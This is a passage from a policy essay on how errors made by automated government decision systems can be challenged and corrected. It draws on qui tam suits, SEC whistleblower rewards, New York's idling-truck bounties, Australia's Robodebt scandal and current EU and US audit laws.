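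The appeals court left two other questions to the trial judge: whether private suits give away power that the Constitution reserves to the president, and whether they prevent the president from ensuring that the law is faithfully carried out. The companies had until 16 October to ask for a rehearing and until 30 November to petition the Supreme Court, according to Holland & Knight (2026). On 12 November the Eleventh Circuit relied on its September decision to revive a second suit (Minsky, 2026, *11th Circ. Revives Fla. Small Biz Qui Tam After Key Ruling*).

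Relators can keep suing for now. Every appeals court that has decided the question has upheld their suits. But three Supreme Court justices have said the Court should consider it, and two Fifth Circuit judges have questioned their own court's earlier approval. The Third Circuit heard Janssen's version of the argument in March 2026 but sent the case to mediation, so it may never rule.

A law that let private people sue over automated decisions on the federal government's behalf would face the same challenge. A bounty should be safer, because the person claiming the reward only supplies evidence, and a public body decides what to do with it.

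### Tips to the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, runs a programme of this safer kind. A whistleblower gives original information to the SEC, which decides whether to bring a case. If the penalties exceed $1 million, the whistleblower receives between 10% and 30% of the money collected. The rewards come from a fund financed by penalties, so they don't reduce what cheated investors get back.

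In the year to September 2024, the SEC paid about $255 million to 47 people. It received almost 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people. Paying only for successful tips doesn't prevent people from sending huge numbers of them, because sending a tip is free. The SEC can bar people who repeatedly file frivolous claims for rewards, and in 2021 it barred two who had filed hundreds.

Berger and Lee, in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, estimated that the programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12–22% in firms newly exposed to whistleblower rewards. They compared these firms with others that already faced similar state laws. This is better than a simple before-and-after count, but the data omit undiscovered fraud, and the programme may also have changed how much fraud people discover.

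If the benefits agency copied the $1 million threshold, the $2.4 million back-pay pattern would qualify for a reward. The 40 people wrongly refused because of their long surnames lost $120,000 between them, so whoever found that error would get nothing.

### New York's idling trucks

New York City pays people to film idling commercial trucks and buses. Idling is generally illegal after three minutes, or one minute next to a school. The city's environmental department reviews each video and decides whether to bring a case. The person who filmed it receives 25% of the fine, or $87.50 of a standard first fine of $350. If the department doesn't act and the person brings the case herself and wins, she receives half.

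People filed more than 100,000 complaints in 2024, and at five minutes per video, officials would need more than 8,000 hours to review them. The number of complaints doesn't show whether trucks idle less than they used to, because more people may be filming. A proper test would measure idling on randomly chosen streets, including streets where nobody films.

The reward also gives a bystander a reason to let a driver keep idling. If she asks the driver to switch off the engine after two minutes, the air is cleaner but she earns nothing, whereas she earns $87.50 if she films quietly for another minute. The benefits agency would create the same problem if it paid people for reporting wrong refusals that had become final but not for helping to correct refusals within the challenge window.

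This scheme has the simplest proof of the three American ones, since anybody can watch the video and count the minutes. It therefore resembles a dispute in which a judge re-runs a program. The back-pay fault is more like an SEC case, in which somebody with access to records has to explain a pattern. All three schemes cover illegal acts, whereas many automated errors break no rule that carries a fine.

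### Robodebt: winning without changing anything

Winning a challenge doesn't necessarily change the system, as people found with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that claimed back welfare payments between 2015 and 2019. The Department of Human Services took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported while claiming benefits.

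Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, when she claimed benefits. Averaging her pay over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, which makes her 13 truthful reports of no income look false and produces a debt. To disprove it, she would have to find payslips that could be several years old. Similarly, the cleaner was refused because her agency treated irregular pay as regular.

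Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaged income couldn't by itself prove a debt. Terry Carney, a law professer who sat on the tribunal, set out the reasons in March 2017. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's higher level, which publishes its decisions, but it didn't. It dealt with the debts of the people who had won their appeals, but kept using averages and sending letters to everyone else. The tribunal's first level didn't publish its rulings, so other people with the same kind of debt couldn't learn that the argument had already succeeded.

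The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the department had failed to act on these decisions. It also found that government lawyers had raised doubts about averaging in 2014, before the scheme began. In 2018, it found, a separate body, the Department of Social Services, received a critical draft opinion from outside lawyers but never had them finalise it. Accepting the tribunal's rulings would have meant giving up more than A$1 billion in expected savings that the government had already counted in its budget.

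Two court cases finally forced the Department of Human Services to act. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, helped Madeleine Masterton to sue in early 2019. The department then recalculated her debt and dropped it, which removed much of the reason for a court to rule. The department could not end the case of the second client, Deanna Amato, as easily because it had already taken her tax refund, and she claimed interest on it.

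In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that the debts had no proper legal basis. In November, more than two and a half years after Carney's ruling, the government stopped raising debts from averages alone and conceded Amato's case. In 2020 it announced refunds of A$721 million for about 470,000 debts. A class action brought further compensation, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million to settle a later claim.

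The department could obey the tribunal's ruling in every individual case and still keep its scheme. A challenge scheme can therefore have independent judges and a high success rate without preventing the same error from happening again. One scandal can't show how often agencies ignore rulings.

### Duties after a confirmed error

A scheme can close this gap by giving the operator duties after a ruling. The most important is to *appeal or apply*. If a judge rejects a method that the operator uses in many cases, the operator must appeal by a fixed date or stop using the method in all of them. Under this rule, the Australian department could not have ignored Carney's reasoning.

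The deadline matters because errors continue while the operator decides how to respond. At 800 wrong refusals a year, each month of delay adds about 67 more and withholds another $200,000. The benefits agency might have 28 days to appeal or apply. If it appealed, it would have to pause refusals that depend on the disputed method, because otherwise it would gain by prolonging the appeal.

Some reversals concern only one person's facts, so the agency also needs a rule for when to check similar files. It could recheck 100 of them whenever five appeals succeed for the same reason, which would cost $2,000 at $20 per file. If a fifth of the 4,000 refusals of people with irregular pay are wrong, the sample should contain about 20 errors, enough to justify checking the rest. Rechecking all 4,000 files would cost $80,000 and could restore $2.4 million. If only five of the 4,000 are wrong, there is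 an 88% chance that the sample contains no errors.

When the agency finds these people, it should pay them without waiting for them to claim. If the 800 people wrongly refused claimed only as often as Medicare Advantage patients appeal (11.5% of the time), 92 of them would receive a total of $276,000 and the agency would keep the other $2.1 million. Some people will still have to supply payslips, but the agency can write to them first, explain what went wrong and offer to get the figures from their employers. The payment should include interest, so that the agency doesn't profit from paying late.

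The agency should also publish each ruling without the person's name, along with how many similar cases it found, how many it corrected and how much it repaid. Advice charities can then use one person's successful challenge to help others. Publication also makes it harder for an agency to prevent a public ruling by paying off each person who sues, as long as the rules let the judge decide the general question after that person has been paid.

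An outside body has to enforce these duties. The Royal Commission recommended a system for bringing important tribunal rulings to the attention of senior officials, and wanted the tribunal to publish such rulings. Both would have made it harder for officials to claim ignorance. But an official who reads a ruling may still ignore it, so an ombudsman or a representative group should be able to ask a court for an order. The legislature could pay the arrears from a separate fund, because an agency that has to take $2.4 million from this year's benefits has a strong reason not to look for old mistakes.

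### What current laws require

No law discussed here imposes all these duties on a benefits agency. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, comes closest for errors in one person's data. The cleaner could demand that the agency correct her recorded monthly income without undue delay, and the agency would normally have to answer within a month. The GDPR also requires organisations to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate, which gives a regulator some basis for asking about other people's files. But it doesn't require an agency to recalculate 4,000 benefits or pay the arrears.

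The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system (whoever develops it or puts their name on it) to correct, disable or withdraw it if it doesn't comply with the Act. The provider must also report serious incidents, which can include breaches of fundamental rights. Because these duties apply to the system as a whole, they could lead the provider to fix the cause of repeated errors. However, the main rules for systems that decide on benefits apply only from December 2027, and a system that complies with the Act can still wrongly refuse someone benefits.

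Several other laws require an audit. The largest online platforms in the EU must pay an independent auditor each year to check whether they comply with the Digital Services Act. The platforms then have a month to respond to the auditor's recommendations and must justify any they don't carry out. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year and to publish a summary. The rule doesn't require employers to stop using a tool that does badly, although laws against discrimination still apply.

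California's legislators have proposed more auditing. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let members of the public report an auditor's misconduct, which is different from disputing a decision. Legislators often rewrite such bills, so anyone relying on these two, or on Illinois's SB 315, should check the latest text and status. They should look for whether people outside the audit can bring a claim and whether anyone must fix a confirmed error.

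In the White House accord of September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and adds no legal duty, so a person harmed by an automated decision can't use it to demand a correction.

### Appointed auditors and open challenge

An appointed auditor samples decisions, while an open challenge relies on outsiders to report errors, so each finds errors that the other misses. The auditor usually comes only once a year and examines only the questions in the contract. In an open challenge, anyone who meets the rules can raise a new question at any time.

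Legislators may prefer auditors because the cost is predictable and the operator knows whom to admit. If the operator also chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, as factory auditors in Gujarat did before researchers changed how they got their work. The operator has less control over an open challenge, because it can't choose everyone who might find an error. A sensible law would use both, so that challengers can use the auditor's sample to decide where to look, and the auditor can use repeated challenges to decide what to test next.

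None of these laws pays outsiders simply for proving that an AI system made a mistake. A whistleblower might earn a share of the money recovered under the False Claims Act if a supplier knowingly lied to the government about its software, or from the SEC if a company misled investors. The SEC's $1 million threshold for rewards can still rule out a payment. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers $225,000 and $175,000 for exaggerating their use of AI, both well below that threshold.

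Both laws reward people for exposing deception, but the back-pay fault is an honest mistake that costs 800 people $3,000 each. A benefits agency that wants outsiders to look for such mistakes has to pay them itself or persuade the legislature to pay them.
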